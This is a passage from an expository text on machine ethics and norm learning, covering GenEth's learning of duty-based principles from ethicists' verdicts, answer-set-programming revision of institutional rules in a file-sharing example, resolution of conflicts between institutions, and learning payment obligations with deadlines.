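The designers of MedEthEx fixed the duties and their scales in advance. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) describes a system that learns them, along with the principle, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents the GenEth system as a general tool for analysing dilemmas. GenEth learns in the same way, starting with no features or duties and with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other.

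A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, and an integer states how far it is present or absent. Each feature gives rise to a duty either to minimise or to maximise it, and a second integer states how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. An action is a tuple (an ordered list) of these duty scores, and a case is a tuple of duty differentials. A principle p(a1,a2), which is true when a1 is preferable to a2, has the following form:

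```
p(a1,a2) if
     (Δd1 >= v11 and ... and Δdm >= v1m)
  or ...
  or (Δd1 >= vn1 and ... and Δdm >= vnm)
```

Each bracketed line is a disjunct with one lower bound for each of the m duties. The learner has to find the number of disjuncts and their bounds.

In the main example, which concerns assisted driving, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave the driver in control. Each action is scored on the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order. In one case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1,1,−1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1,−1,1). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the positive example is the first set of scores minus the second, (0,2,−2).

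Subtracting in the opposite order gives (0,−2,2), which is the negative example because, if taking control is preferable to leaving the driver in control, the reverse cannot also be true. Each verdict therefore yields two examples, and the ethicist never has to think up negative ones.

Because the principle sets only lower bounds, it builds in the ethical assumption that satisfying a duty better never counts against an action. If a negative example is at least as high as a positive example on every duty, no principle of this form can accept the positive example and reject the negative one, because any bounds that admit the first also admit the second. GenEth checks for the simplest case of this problem by requiring the preferable action to do better than the alternative on at least one duty.

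The tuples also do not record who is affected. Predicate logic could express relations between people, but Anderson and Anderson argue that ethical principles do not need it because GenEth can add features whenever the cases require them. An ethicist would still have to add separate features for harm to the driver and harm to a pedestrian to distinguish between them.

### The algorithm on two cases

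In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The system should leave the driver in control, which gives the positive example (0,0,2) and the negative example (0,0,−2). At this point, every duty score lies between −1 and 1, so every differential lies between −2 and 2.

GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2,−2,−2), which admit both examples. It then raises the bounds until they exclude the negative example. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, so the principle becomes (−2,−2,−1).

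Case 2 is the drifting driver. GenEth starts again from (−2,−2,−2) with both cases:

```
positive:  (0,0,2)    (0,2,-2)
negative:  (0,0,-2)   (0,-2,2)
```

A bound of −1 for autonomy excludes (0,0,−2), and a bound of −1 for staying in lane excludes (0,−2,2). The bounds are now (−2,−1,−1). They still admit case 1, but they exclude case 2, whose autonomy differential is −2. GenEth keeps this disjunct for case 1 and opens another at (−2,−2,−2) to recover case 2. In the new disjunct, raising the bound for staying in lane to 1 excludes both negative examples, whose values for that duty are 0 and −2. The result is:

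```
(-2,-1,-1):  Δlane >= -1 and Δautonomy >= -1
(-2, 1,-2):  Δlane >= 1
```

An action is now preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, or if it is not much worse on either lane-keeping or the driver's autonomy. Other bounds would also have fit the two cases, but GenEth uses these because it favors the most general principle.

### The principle from six cases

Case 3, in which the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, introduces two more duties: keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to persons. The existing principle already gives the right verdict, so it stays as it is. Case 4 forces a change. Its negative example, (−1,0,2,0,−4), meets the bounds for lane and autonomy, so GenEth adds a bound for imminent harm to that disjunct. It also adds a disjunct for preventing collisions. After six cases, the principle is:

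```
1.  Δlane >= 1
2.  Δcollision >= 1
3.  Δharm >= 1
4.  Δspeed >= 1 and Δharm >= -1
5.  Δlane >= -1 and Δautonomy >= -1 and Δspeed >= -1 and Δharm >= -1
```

Here `collision` and `harm` stand for preventing collisions and preventing harm, so a higher number is better. The table lists the differentials in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

| Case | Situation | Preferable action | Differentials | Disjuncts satisfied |
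|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead, driver moves into a clear lane | Leave driver in control | (0,0,2,0,0) | 5 |
| 2 | Driver drifts in and out of the lane, nothing ahead | Take control | (0,2,−2,0,0) | 1 |
| 3 | Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave driver in control | (0,0,2,−2,2) | 3 |
| 4 | Driver, alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | (1,0,−2,0,4) | 2 and 3 |
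| 5 | Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0,0,−2,4,0) | 4 |
| 6 | Person ahead, no way to change lanes, driver has not begun to brake | Take control | (0,0,−2,0,2) | 3 |

Anderson and Anderson assign case 1 to disjunct 4 and case 5 to disjunct 5, but the formulas show that case 1 satisfies disjunct 5 and case 5 satisfies disjunct 4. None of the six negative examples satisfies any disjunct, so the principle is complete and consistent.

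Disjunct 4 uses a lower bound to express an exception. It favours the action that keeps closer to the speed limit, unless that action does much worse at preventing harm. In the hospital case, taking control would be 2 better on keeping to the speed limit but 2 worse on preventing harm, so the exception applies. A rule in answer set programming would state the same exception with `not`.

Disjunct 2 is unnecessary because the only case that satisfies it, case 4, also satisfies disjunct 3. The algorithm never removes a disjunct that a later one has made redundant, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the ethicists' verdicts required a separate rule about collisions.

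The scores need to be checked as carefully as the rules. In case 6, where the car is about to hit a person, the differential for preventing harm is 2. In case 4, where a driver is caught between a bale of hay and the vehicle behind, it is 4. The danger to the driver therefore counts as more serious than the danger to the pedestrian, which few people would accept without an explanation. This discrepancy does not affect the verdicts in these cases, because disjunct 3 requires a differential of only 1, but it could matter in a principle that had to weigh one harm against another.

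### When two identical cases have opposite verdicts

If two cases have the same scores and opposite verdicts, no principle can fit both. In the slogan task, the designer would have learned from such a conflict only that some predicate was missing. GenEth presents the conflict to the ethicist, who can change one of the verdicts, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale for an existing feature.

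*GENETH*, an earlier paper by Anderson and Anderson, shows how this works for a system that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses, the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the medication, so notifying the overseer is right, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm.

The medication would make the next patient only a little more comfortable, and the ethicist decides that not notifying is preferable. Since the preferable action lacks the benefit, GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit and prompts the ethicist to confirm it. The ethicist rejects this, so the duty must be to maximise benefit. Nothing recorded so far then supports the preferable action, so GenEth prompts for something that does, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

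Two later cases contradict this one. In the first, the medication would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist wants the overseer to know. The duty scores are the same as for the patient who would be a little more comfortable, because the scale for benefit runs only from −1 to 1. The ethicist extends it to run from −2 to 2. In the second, the benefit is small again, but the patient does not respond at all. The ethicist prefers to notify and adds interaction as a new feature. The final principle is:

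```
p(notify, do not notify) if
     Δharm >= 1
  or Δinteraction >= 1
  or Δbenefit >= 3
  or Δharm >= -1 and Δbenefit >= -3 and
     Δautonomy >= -1 and Δinteraction >= -1
```

This procedure requires the ethicist to state how two cases differ. For example, a patient's silence obviously differs from refusal, but the earlier features could not express the difference.

The finer scale for benefit is harder to assess. The ethicist gave the large benefit a higher score after deciding that it justified notifying the overseer. If a new patient's symptoms are troublesome but not debilitating, whoever enters the case has to choose between a score of 1 and a score of 2 without guidance from the principle, and this choice can determine the verdict.

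An ethicist can also remove any contradiction by adding a feature present in only one of the two cases, whether or not it matters morally. The principle's consistency is therefore no evidence that its features are the right ones. Anderson and Anderson count it as validation that GenEth arrived at the three duties of MedEthEx and an equivalent principle without starting with them. But the ethicist in the dialogue supplied those duties, so the exercise shows that GenEth's questions can elicit them from someone who has them in mind. Ethicists who did not know the earlier system might have named others.

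### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson devised a variant of the Turing test. An ethicist and the system respond to the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons did not specify how many that would be.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminding, treatment reconsideration (the dilemma from MedEthEx), search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were training cases. The driving questions, for example, were the six cases above and two new ones. In one of the new cases the driver mildly exceeds the speed limit, and in the other the driver is alone and starts to brake for a bale of hay.

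Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. The project's own ethicist was one of the five and agreed with the system on every question. The other four disagreed with it on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so 95 of their 112 answers (85%) matched. If each question offered the two actions of its dilemma, guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

These figures are evidence that the verdicts are not just one person's opinion. The ethicists read descriptions of the situations rather than tuples of scores, so their agreement gives some support to both the scoring and the principles.

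The test provides much less evidence about learning. On the training questions, the system returns verdicts the project gave it, so agreement there measures whether other ethicists share those verdicts. The new questions do test the learned principle, but the 88% combines both kinds of question. The project's ethicist also gave the same answer as the system to every question, so that ethicist's answers would have matched those of the other four equally often. The test therefore can't separate the quality of the learned principles from how widely other ethicists share one colleague's opinions. A test that used only new cases and compared the principles with a simpler rule would be more informative.

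Anderson and Anderson expect they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer. This might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also weaken the test, because an ethicist who reads a description written around the system's features is less likely to notice a consideration that the system leaves out.

### Relying on the consensus of ethicists

All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson conclude that there was a consensus on all 28, but they also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. If consensus requires unanimity, this rule would bar machines from deciding 11 of the 28 dilemmas. If it requires only a majority, the rule excludes very little, because five people choosing between two options always produce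 a majority.

Treatment reconsideration, the domain where the project began, was the most contested. Anderson and Anderson answer that a system is less likely to operate there because the decision is so ethically sensitive, and they expect more agreement elsewhere. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. The journal article *GenEth* (2018) again predicts a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems. The low disagreement in the other three domains fits this prediction, but a test with five ethicists and 28 questions gives it only slight support.

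Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any reliance on ethicists' intuitions. They point out that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation can influence moral intuitions. The Andersons had defended their reliance on ethicists in 2011 by arguing that long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise. Hooker and Kim reply that ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. They acknowledge in a footnote that their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite examines whether ethicists act on their beliefs, and people can judge well and still behave badly.

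Their objection about cases without a consensus is stronger. A machine may find itself in a situation where every option, including doing nothing, is a choice. The Andersons' later work makes this problem concrete. They used GenEth to develop a principle for a small humanoid robot in elder care, which can recharge, remind a patient to take medication, look for tasks, engage with the patient, warn someone who does not comply or notify an overseer. The robot scores these actions on seven duties, sorts them by ethical preference and performs the highest-ranked one. It can't stop acting whenever ethicists disagree, since waiting may also leave a patient without help. (Sorting also requires that the principle never prefer each of two actions to the other, which a good fit to the training cases does not guarantee.)

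In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that if competing duties are very closely tied, the machine can choose either option when time runs out. That is reasonable for a near tie, where little depends on the choice, but it doesn't resolve a case in which half of the ethicists are certain that an action is right and the other half are equally certain that it is wrong.

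Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent, without using verdicts on cases. On their account, an action is wrong if the reasons for it could no longer hold once everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test because nobody would believe the lies if everyone lied when it was convenient.

They also argue that the Andersons' scores cannot protect autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which raises its share price for ten thousand shareholders. They say that if each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. This calculation assumes that the system adds up the scores, which neither MedEthEx nor GenEth does. The clause `Δautonomy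 >= 3` in MedEthEx makes a fully autonomous refusal decisive however large the benefit on the other side. A learned principle could protect the manager in the same way if its training cases included one in which ethicists put a single person's autonomy ahead of a large benefit to others.

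## Revising the rules of an institution with answer set programming

GenEth builds a principle from scratch using an ethicist's verdicts, but the designer of an institution usually already has a draft of the rules. The draft may give the right outcome in most situations and the wrong one in a few, and the designer wants to correct those few without changing the rest. Corapi and colleagues treat this as a learning problem with the draft as part of the input. Their cases are sequences of events, because whether an institution permits an act can depend on what people did earlier.

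The example is a set of rules for sharing files. Each file consists of blocks, and at the start only one copy of each block exists. Agents download blocks from one another, but after each download an agent must share a block before downloading again. Agents with VIP status are exempt. Any other agent that downloads again without sharing commits both a violation and a misuse, and loses the power to download because of the misuse.

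### Events, powers and permissions

A formal institution consists of events, fluents, an initial state and two sets of rules that connect the events to the fluents. An observer could record some events, such as Alice sending Bob a request for a block. Others, such as a violation, exist only within the institution. Generation rules state when one event counts as another. *Learning and discovering norms in the context of multi-agent systems* (Athakravi, 2011) gives the example of a shooting that counts as murder. Consequence rules state which fluents an event starts or ends.

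The fluents cover permissions, obligations, powers and facts about the domain, such as who holds which block. A power differs from a permission. In Athakravi's example, a prime minister and cabinet have the power to take their country to war, but a private citizen does not, so a citizen's declaration of war has no effect. Someone who has a power but no permission to use it can still perform the action, but commits a violation by doing so. An agent who has not shared a block lacks permission to download, and an agent who has committed a misuse lacks the power to download.

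Corapi and colleagues start from this draft, shown here with slightly shorter names:

```
1. initiated(hasblock(X,B),T) :- occurred(myDownload(X,B),T).
2. initiated(perm(myDownload(X,B)),T) :- occurred(myShare(X),T).
3. terminated(pow(myDownload(X,B)),T) :- occurred(misuse(X),T).
4. terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),T) :- occurred(myDownload(X,B),T).
5. occurred(myDownload(X,B),T) :-
       occurred(download(Y,Y,B),T), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),T).
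6. occurred(myShare(X),T) :-
       occurred(download(Y,X,B),T), holdsat(hasblock(X,B),T).
```

The observed event `download(X,Y,B)` is a request by X to Y for block B. The events `myDownload` and `myShare` belong to the institution. Rules 1 to 4 are consequence rules: downloading a block gives the agent that block, sharing gives permission to download, misuse ends the power to download, and downloading ends the permission. Rules 5 and 6 are generation rules, which should make a request count as a download by X and a share by Y if Y holds the block.

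The draft has three faults. Rule 5 has `Y` where it should have `X`, so it applies only to agents who send requests to themselves. Rule 4 omits the exemption for VIPs, and no rule specifies what counts as misuse.

With correct rules, one request changes the state in three steps. Suppose Alice has not shared anything since her last download and asks Bob for block x4, which he holds. First, the program derives all the events that the request counts as, here a download by Alice and a share by Bob. Second, it adds a violation for each event that lacked permission, such as Alice's download, and for each unfulfilled obligation, which may have a deadline. Third, it applies the consequence rules to all these events, so Alice now holds x4 and Bob may download again.

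If the trace specifies an event for every step, the program has exactly one answer set, and the solver computes it in time proportional to the number of steps. If some events are missing, the solver has to search through every way of filling the gaps, which makes the problem NP-complete.

### The nearest program that fits

To revise a draft, the designer divides the program into a fixed part and a revisable part. By default, the generation and consequence rules are revisable, and the general rules for persistence and violations are fixed. The designer also supplies use cases and mode declarations. The default templates allow any institutional event, or the start or end of any fluent, as the head of a rule. They allow any event, and any relation that never changes, such as `isVIP`, as a condition. Corapi and colleagues leave the final choice of templates to the designer because adding templates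 covers more possible repairs but lengthens the computation.

An edit can delete a rule, add a fact, add a condition to a rule, or delete a condition from a rule. The distance between two programs is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. For example, adding `not court_order(A)` to the norm on client data produces a program at distance 1. Adding a new rule with a single condition produces a program at distance 2, because one edit adds the rule's head as a fact and another adds the condition.

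A revised program solves the task if its rules fit the templates, it produces the expected outcomes of all the use cases in every answer set, and no other program that meets these two conditions is closer to the draft. Corapi and colleagues mention that a designer could also weight the edits differently.

A learner that looks for the shortest hypothesis drops every condition that the cases don't require, whereas one that looks for the program nearest to the draft keeps each of the draft's conditions unless a use case gives a reason to remove it. The second approach uses the draft as evidence about the intended norm, which is sensible if the designer wrote most of the draft correctly. But an incorrect repair may need fewer edits than the correct one, and the learner will then choose the incorrect one.

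### Turning edits into something to learn

An ILP system adds rules to a program and does not edit the rules that are already there. Corapi and colleagues therefore rewrite the draft so that each possible edit corresponds to a fact or rule that the system can add. Rule 4 becomes:

```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),T) :-
    try(4,1,occurred(myDownload(X,B),T)),
    not exception(4,terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),T),B).

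try(4,1,occurred(myDownload(X,B),T)) :-
    not del(4,1), occurred(myDownload(X,B),T).
try(4,1,occurred(myDownload(X,B),T)) :- del(4,1).
```

The numbers identify condition 1 of rule 4. As long as the learner adds nothing, `try` holds exactly when the original condition holds, and there are no exceptions, so the rule works as before. If the learner adds the fact `del(4,1)`, `try` always holds, which amounts to deleting the condition. The learner can also add a rule for `exception`, such as this one:

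```
exception(4,terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),T),B) :- isVIP(X).
```

The exception stops rule 4 from applying to VIPs, which has the same effect as adding `not isVIP(X)` to the rule. The final `B` in `exception` passes on a variable that occurs only in the body of the original rule, so the exception can refer to the block the agent downloaded.

The same device can also add a positive condition. To require that X made a request, the learner adds an exception for cases where X did not make one, and the two negations cancel out. In a rerun of the example, Athakravi included a template for the absence of a request, which makes this edit possible.

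The learner in this system is ASPAL (short for ASP Abductive Learning). Instead of first constructing a Kernel Set, as XHAIL does, it lets the solver choose among all the rules that the templates allow, up to a maximum number of new rules. It treats this choice as an abductive problem, in which the solver looks for assumptions about which rules exist. The exception for VIPs, for example, corresponds to three of them:

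```
rule(0,0,(e4,(),())).
rule(0,1,(isv,(),(1))).
rule(0,2,last).
```

The first number in each line identifies the new rule and the second gives a position within it. The head, at position 0, uses the template `e4`, an exception to rule 4. The condition at position 1 uses the template `isv`, which stands for `isVIP`, and the 1 in its last bracket links the condition to the agent variable in the head. The word `last` marks the end of the rule.

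For each template, ASPAL adds a general rule to the program that takes effect only if the solver makes a matching assumption. The solver then looks for a set of assumptions under which all the expected outcomes hold. Its built-in optimisation can minimise the number of assumptions that correspond to edits, so the same software can compute the consequences of the norms and search for the smallest revision.

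Finally, a translation step turns the result back into ordinary rules. It leaves out each deleted condition and adds each exception as a negated condition. An exception with two conditions fails if either of them fails, so the original rule becomes two rules, each with one of the conditions negated. If the two conditions share a variable, the translation keeps the exception as a separate predicate, much like `excused(A)` in the norm on client data. An exception with no conditions always applies, so the translation deletes the original rule.

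### Alice, Bob and the exempt Charlie

The use case involves Alice, Bob and Charlie, who is a VIP. After a start event at step 0, they make six requests:

| Step | Request | Expected outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice asks Bob for x3 | No violation | Her first download |
| 2 | Charlie asks Bob for x3 | Not stated | |
| 3 | Bob asks Alice for x1 | No violation | His first download |
| 4 | Charlie asks Alice for x1 | No violation | He has not shared since step 2, but he is a VIP |
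| 5 | Alice asks Charlie for x5 | No violation | She shared at steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Alice asks Bob for x4 | Violation | She has not shared since step 5 |

The draft fails this test. Nobody in the trace sends a request to themselves, so rule 5 never applies, no download takes place, and the program cannot derive Alice's violation at step 6. The first revision changes two rules:

```
4. terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),T) :-
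       not isVIP(X), occurred(myDownload(X,B),T).
5. occurred(myDownload(X,B),T) :- holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),T).
```

The change to rule 4 is correct, but rule 5 now means that every agent downloads every available block at every step, even if no one has asked for it.

This absurd rule still produces all five expected outcomes, because rule 6 continues to track who actually shares. Alice's supposed downloads at step 1 end her permission. She gets it back by sharing at steps 3 and 4, so she has permission at steps 4 and 5 but not at step 6. Bob shares at steps 1 and 2, so he has permission at step 3. Charlie never loses his. (When one event starts a fluent and another ends it at the same step, this calculation lets the fluent continue, as the general event-calculus rules given earlier do.)

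The definition of distance helps explain why the learner proposed this rule. Deleting a condition from rule 5 and adding one to rule 4 takes two edits. The correct repair also adds the condition `occurred(download(X,Y,B),T)` to rule 5, so it takes three. Both repairs satisfy the use case, so choosing the nearest program excludes the correct one.

The learner gave no warning because the revision satisfied everything the designer had asked for, and the original use case ruled out violations only for four particular downloads. The designer noticed the problem by listing all violations in the revised program's answer set. At step 2, for example, Alice committed violations by downloading x3 and x4, although the only request at that step came from Charlie.

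The designer then replaced the expected outcomes with stricter ones. Alice must commit a violation by downloading x4 at step 6, and nobody may commit a download violation at any other step. Alice must also commit a misuse at step 6, and nobody may commit one at any other step. The next revision corrected all three faults:

```
4. terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),T) :-
       not isVIP(X), occurred(myDownload(X,B),T).
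5. occurred(myDownload(X,B),T) :-
       occurred(download(X,Y,B),T), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),T).
7. occurred(misuse(X),T) :- occurred(viol(myDownload(X,B)),T).
```

This program is at distance 5 from the draft under the definition, counting one edit for the exemption, two for the mistyped variable and two for the new rule. The solver iClingo found it in 23 seconds on an iMac with a 2.8 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo processor and 4 GB of memory.

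The final rules match the description of the file-sharing system, but the use case does not test all of them. Nothing happens after step 6, so no expected outcome depends on whether misuse ends the power to download. The use case also includes no request to an agent who lacks the block, so it provides no evidence for the condition `hasblock(Y,B)` in rule 5. The designer included that condition in the draft, and it remained because removing it would have counted as an edit. A search for the shortest rules, rather than for the program nearest the draft, could have dropped this correct condition.

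Athakravi's rerun shows how much depended on the outcomes about misuse. It used the same draft and trace and allowed only one violation, Alice's at step 6, but it did not specify when misuse should occur. The learner returned two suggestions. One makes the correct changes to rules 4 and 5. The other includes this new rule:

```
occurred(misuse(X),T) :- isVIP(X).
```

Under this rule, VIPs commit a misuse at every step just by being VIPs. Rule 3 then ends Charlie's power to download. Since a request without that power does not count as a download in the formal model, Charlie never commits a violation. The rule satisfies the use case by preventing Charlie, the one agent who should have been free to download without restriction, from downloading.

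This second suggestion also adds a condition to rule 4. Athakravi prints the suggestion's rule 5 once with the mistyped variable and once without, but only the corrected version can produce Alice's violation. With the typo fixed, this suggestion is at distance 5 from the draft and the correct suggestion is at distance 3, so always choosing the nearest program would have rejected the rule about VIPs. The stricter use case of Corapi and colleagues would also have rejected it, because that use case forbids misuse before step 6.

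Distance from the draft is therefore an unreliable guide to which revision is right. It favoured an absurd rule in the first attempt by Corapi and colleagues, but counts against an absurd rule in Athakravi's rerun. Corapi and colleagues leave the designer to choose among the proposed revisions, but the effects of an edited rule can be hard to foresee from its text. Most of Athakravi's thesis develops a way to generate questions whose answers distinguish between rival revisions. The thesis also uses a more efficient encoding of the learning task, which took 6.26 seconds on average over five runs, whereas earlier encodings could run out of memory.

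The file-sharing case shows that the method can repair three kinds of fault at once. It is a single small example with a known answer, so it does not show how often the method would find the right repair when an institution's designer does not already know what is wrong.

### What the guarantees require

Corapi and colleagues state a theorem that a hypothesis solves an ASPAL learning task if and only if it corresponds to a set of assumptions under which all the expected outcomes hold in every answer set. The method is therefore sound, meaning that every hypothesis it returns fits the use cases, and complete, meaning that it can find every hypothesis within the language bias that fits them. The revision procedure also has these properties if the solver is correct. The theorem does not rule out the absurd version of rule 5, because it concerns only whether a program fits the use cases.

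They also claim that the revisions converge, in the limit, to the program the designer has in mind. This requires the language bias to include a program with the intended behaviour. If `isVIP` had no template, for example, no number of use cases would lead to the correct exemption. The designer must also supply a complete set of correct use cases, which together specify the right outcome for every possible course of events.

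Corapi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ideal case. Three agents and five blocks allow 30 possible requests, not counting requests to oneself, so there are 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of six requests. A designer doesn't need to judge them all, because most differ only in names or in details that the rules ignore. But to tell which sequences are redundant, the designer needs some knowledge of the correct rules, which is what the designer hopes to learn.

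The convergence claim also applies only to behaviour. No use case can distinguish two programs that give the same outcome for every trace, so the learned text could still differ from the rule the designer would have written.

Every use case must also be correct, because a solution has to satisfy all of them. One mistaken expectation can distort the revision or leave the learner with no solution. Corapi and colleagues propose giving each use case a level of confidence, which the learner could use to select the most likely revision, but leave this to future work.

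### When two institutions disagree

The groups at Bath and Tokyo's National Institute of Informatics that took part in this work later applied theory revision to conflicts between sets of rules. Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation*, consider regulations that have to comply with a superior law but may come into conflict with it when that law changes. In their case study, a university has to change its studentship programme because the government has introduced new immigration regulations.

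The system runs the same scenario through formal models of the institution's rules and the superior law, and checks whether the outcomes contradict each other. Each contradiction serves as a use case from which ILP learns a revision of the rules that caused it. The designer no longer has to state what should happen in each scenario, because the superior law determines it.

Conflicts also arise without any change in the law. *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) describes organisations in which several institutions, each with its own remit, govern the same participants. *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (Li, 2014) develops a general method for finding and removing such conflicts.

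Li distinguishes weak and strong conflicts. In a weak conflict, a fluent such as a permission holds in one institution but not in another at the same time. If the institutions disagree about a permission, an agent can avoid violating a norm by not performing the action. In a strong conflict, one institution obliges the agent to do something that another does not permit, so the agent will violate a norm whatever it does.

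In the thesis's main example, an institution called Castle obliges every registered male over sixteen to serve in the army. Two other institutions, Lord and Realm, introduce an exemption for only sons. Tom, an only son, registers. Once the exemption takes effect, he is exempt under the rules of Lord and Realm, but Castle still obliges him to serve.

The detection program reports a strong conflict between Castle and each of the other two. This seems to misrepresent the exemption, which would normally free Tom from having to serve without forbidding him to. In the model, the exemption ends Tom's permission to serve as well as his obligation, and anything not permitted is prohibited. If Lord and Realm had kept the permission, Tom could have satisfied all three institutions by joining the army, and the conflict over his obligation would have been weak.

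The program can check a particular trace for conflicts, or the solver can generate every possible trace up to a chosen length and keep those that lead to a conflict. If it finds none, the institutions are free of conflicts up to that length. This check is more thorough than testing a handful of use cases, but it can miss conflicts that need a longer sequence of events.

To resolve the conflicts, Li built a system called CI-RES on top of ASPAL. It turns each conflict into a negative example, something the revised rules must not produce. The designer ranks all the institutions, and in each conflict CI-RES revises the lower-ranked one. It counts each added or removed condition as one change and searches for the revision with the fewest changes.

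CI-RES can't always resolve all the conflicts at once. Suppose institution X outranks Y, Y outranks Z, and Y conflicts with both. Y must be revised to resolve its conflict with X, but it must stay fixed as the standard for revising Z. CI-RES therefore selects the largest set of conflicts in which no institution is both revised and used as a standard, resolves those, and repeats the process with the rest.

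Li argues that the process must end because a revision reduces the number of conflicts and never introduces new ones. Li's reason is that the revision makes the institutions agree on the disputed fluent, but an edited rule can also affect other times and other people. Suppose Castle ranks lowest and CI-RES adds `not onlySon(Person)` to Castle's rule on military service. Castle would then never oblige Tom to serve. In Li's trace, however, Lord and Realm oblige him to serve from his registration until the exemption takes effect, so the revision would create a disagreement about that interval. Running the detection program again would reveal the new conflict, but the argument that the process always ends would no longer hold.

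The ranking also determines in advance which norm is right. That is appropriate for secondary legislation, which has to comply with the superior law. It is harder to justify for another of Li's case studies, which models Facebook's rules together with EU privacy law and US surveillance law. Neither legal system is subordinate to the other, so someone has to decide which one the learner may revise.

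## Learning obligations with deadlines from recorded behaviour

The designer of the file-sharing institution wrote down what should happen in each trace, but most records of behaviour contain no such expectations. A customer's accounts, for example, show when invoices arrived and when the customer paid them, but not when the customer was obliged to pay, and they may not show which payments were late. A learner that works from such records has to infer the obligation itself, including when it came into force and when it ended.

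### An obligation with a deadline as a program

The following program represents the norm that a customer must pay an invoice within seven days. It uses the general event-calculus rules given earlier, under which a fluent holds from the step after its start until something ends it. `happens(E,T)` means that event E occurs on day T, and `obliged(pay(I),D)` is the obligation to pay invoice I by day D.

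```
% what starts the obligation
initiatedAt(obliged(pay(I),T+7),T) :- happens(invoice(I),T).

% what fulfils it
terminatedAt(obliged(pay(I),D),T) :-
    holdsAt(obliged(pay(I),D),T), happens(pay(I),T).

% what counts as missing it
happens(viol(pay(I)),D) :-
    holdsAt(obliged(pay(I),D),D), not happens(pay(I),D).

% what follows a violation
terminatedAt(obliged(pay(I),D),D) :- happens(viol(pay(I)),D).
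initiatedAt(obliged(pay_with_fee(I),T+14),T) :-
    happens(viol(pay(I)),T).
```

An invoice that arrives on day 0 starts an obligation to pay by day 7. If the customer pays on day 3, the obligation ends. If the customer still has not paid on day 7, the program derives a violation, which ends the original obligation and starts a new one to pay the invoice plus a fee by day 21. Because the fluent includes the invoice and the due date, the program can track several invoices at once.

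If a customer pays on the day the invoice arrives, the program still starts the obligation one day later and wrongly derives a violation on day 7. Adding `not happens(pay(I),T)` to the first rule corrects this.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar program but treats an act at the deadline as late, so the norm about invoices would need a deadline of 8. It also distinguishes an obligation to start an act in time from an obligation to finish it in time. For an invoice, this is the difference between ordering a transfer by day 7 and having the money arrive by day 7. The learner takes these conventions as given in the background rules, so a learned deadline is meaningful only in combination with them.

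Researchers also model the consequences of a violation differently. The norms in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) include a condition, a deadline and a sanction. Shams and colleagues give each norm a penalty, which an agent that breaks the norm subtracts from the value of the goals its plan achieves. In their emergency scenario, running a hospital is worth 25, and failing to stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. If leaving the water on were the only way to run the hospital, the agent would gain a net 15 by breaking the norm. A log of such an agent's behaviour would contain deliberate violations, which look like ordinary conduct unless someone has labelled them.

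### Inferring an obligation that nobody recorded

In the tasks about client data and slogans, the examples were instances of the head of the rule. Here, the rules must conclude that an obligation starts or ends, but the log records only invoices, payments and perhaps violations. The learner therefore has to work out when the obligation held and find rules that explain why it held then, and each depends on the other.

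Suppose the log records a violation on day 7 and the background knowledge includes the rule for violations. The learner can infer that an obligation due on day 7 was in force on that day. It must have started between day 0 and day 6, and nothing can have ended it in the meantime. Any event on those seven days could have started it. A trace without a violation is even less informative, because payment or something else may have ended the obligation, or there may never have been one.

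A mistake about how the obligation starts can also hide a mistake about how it ends. Suppose that the firm sends a reminder on day 6 to every customer who has not yet paid. The learner could then propose a single rule:

```
initiatedAt(obliged(pay(I),T+1),T) :- happens(reminder(I),T).
```

Customers who paid on day 3 or day 5 received no reminder, so under this rule they never had an obligation, and the learner doesn't need a second rule saying that payment ends it. A customer who ignores the reminder commits a violation on day 7, as in the log. This hypothesis is shorter than the correct pair of rules, so a preference for short hypotheses favours it. The mistake matters when a clerk forgets to send a reminder, because the customer could then pay at any time, or not at all, without violating the learned rule.

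### Three payments and four deadlines

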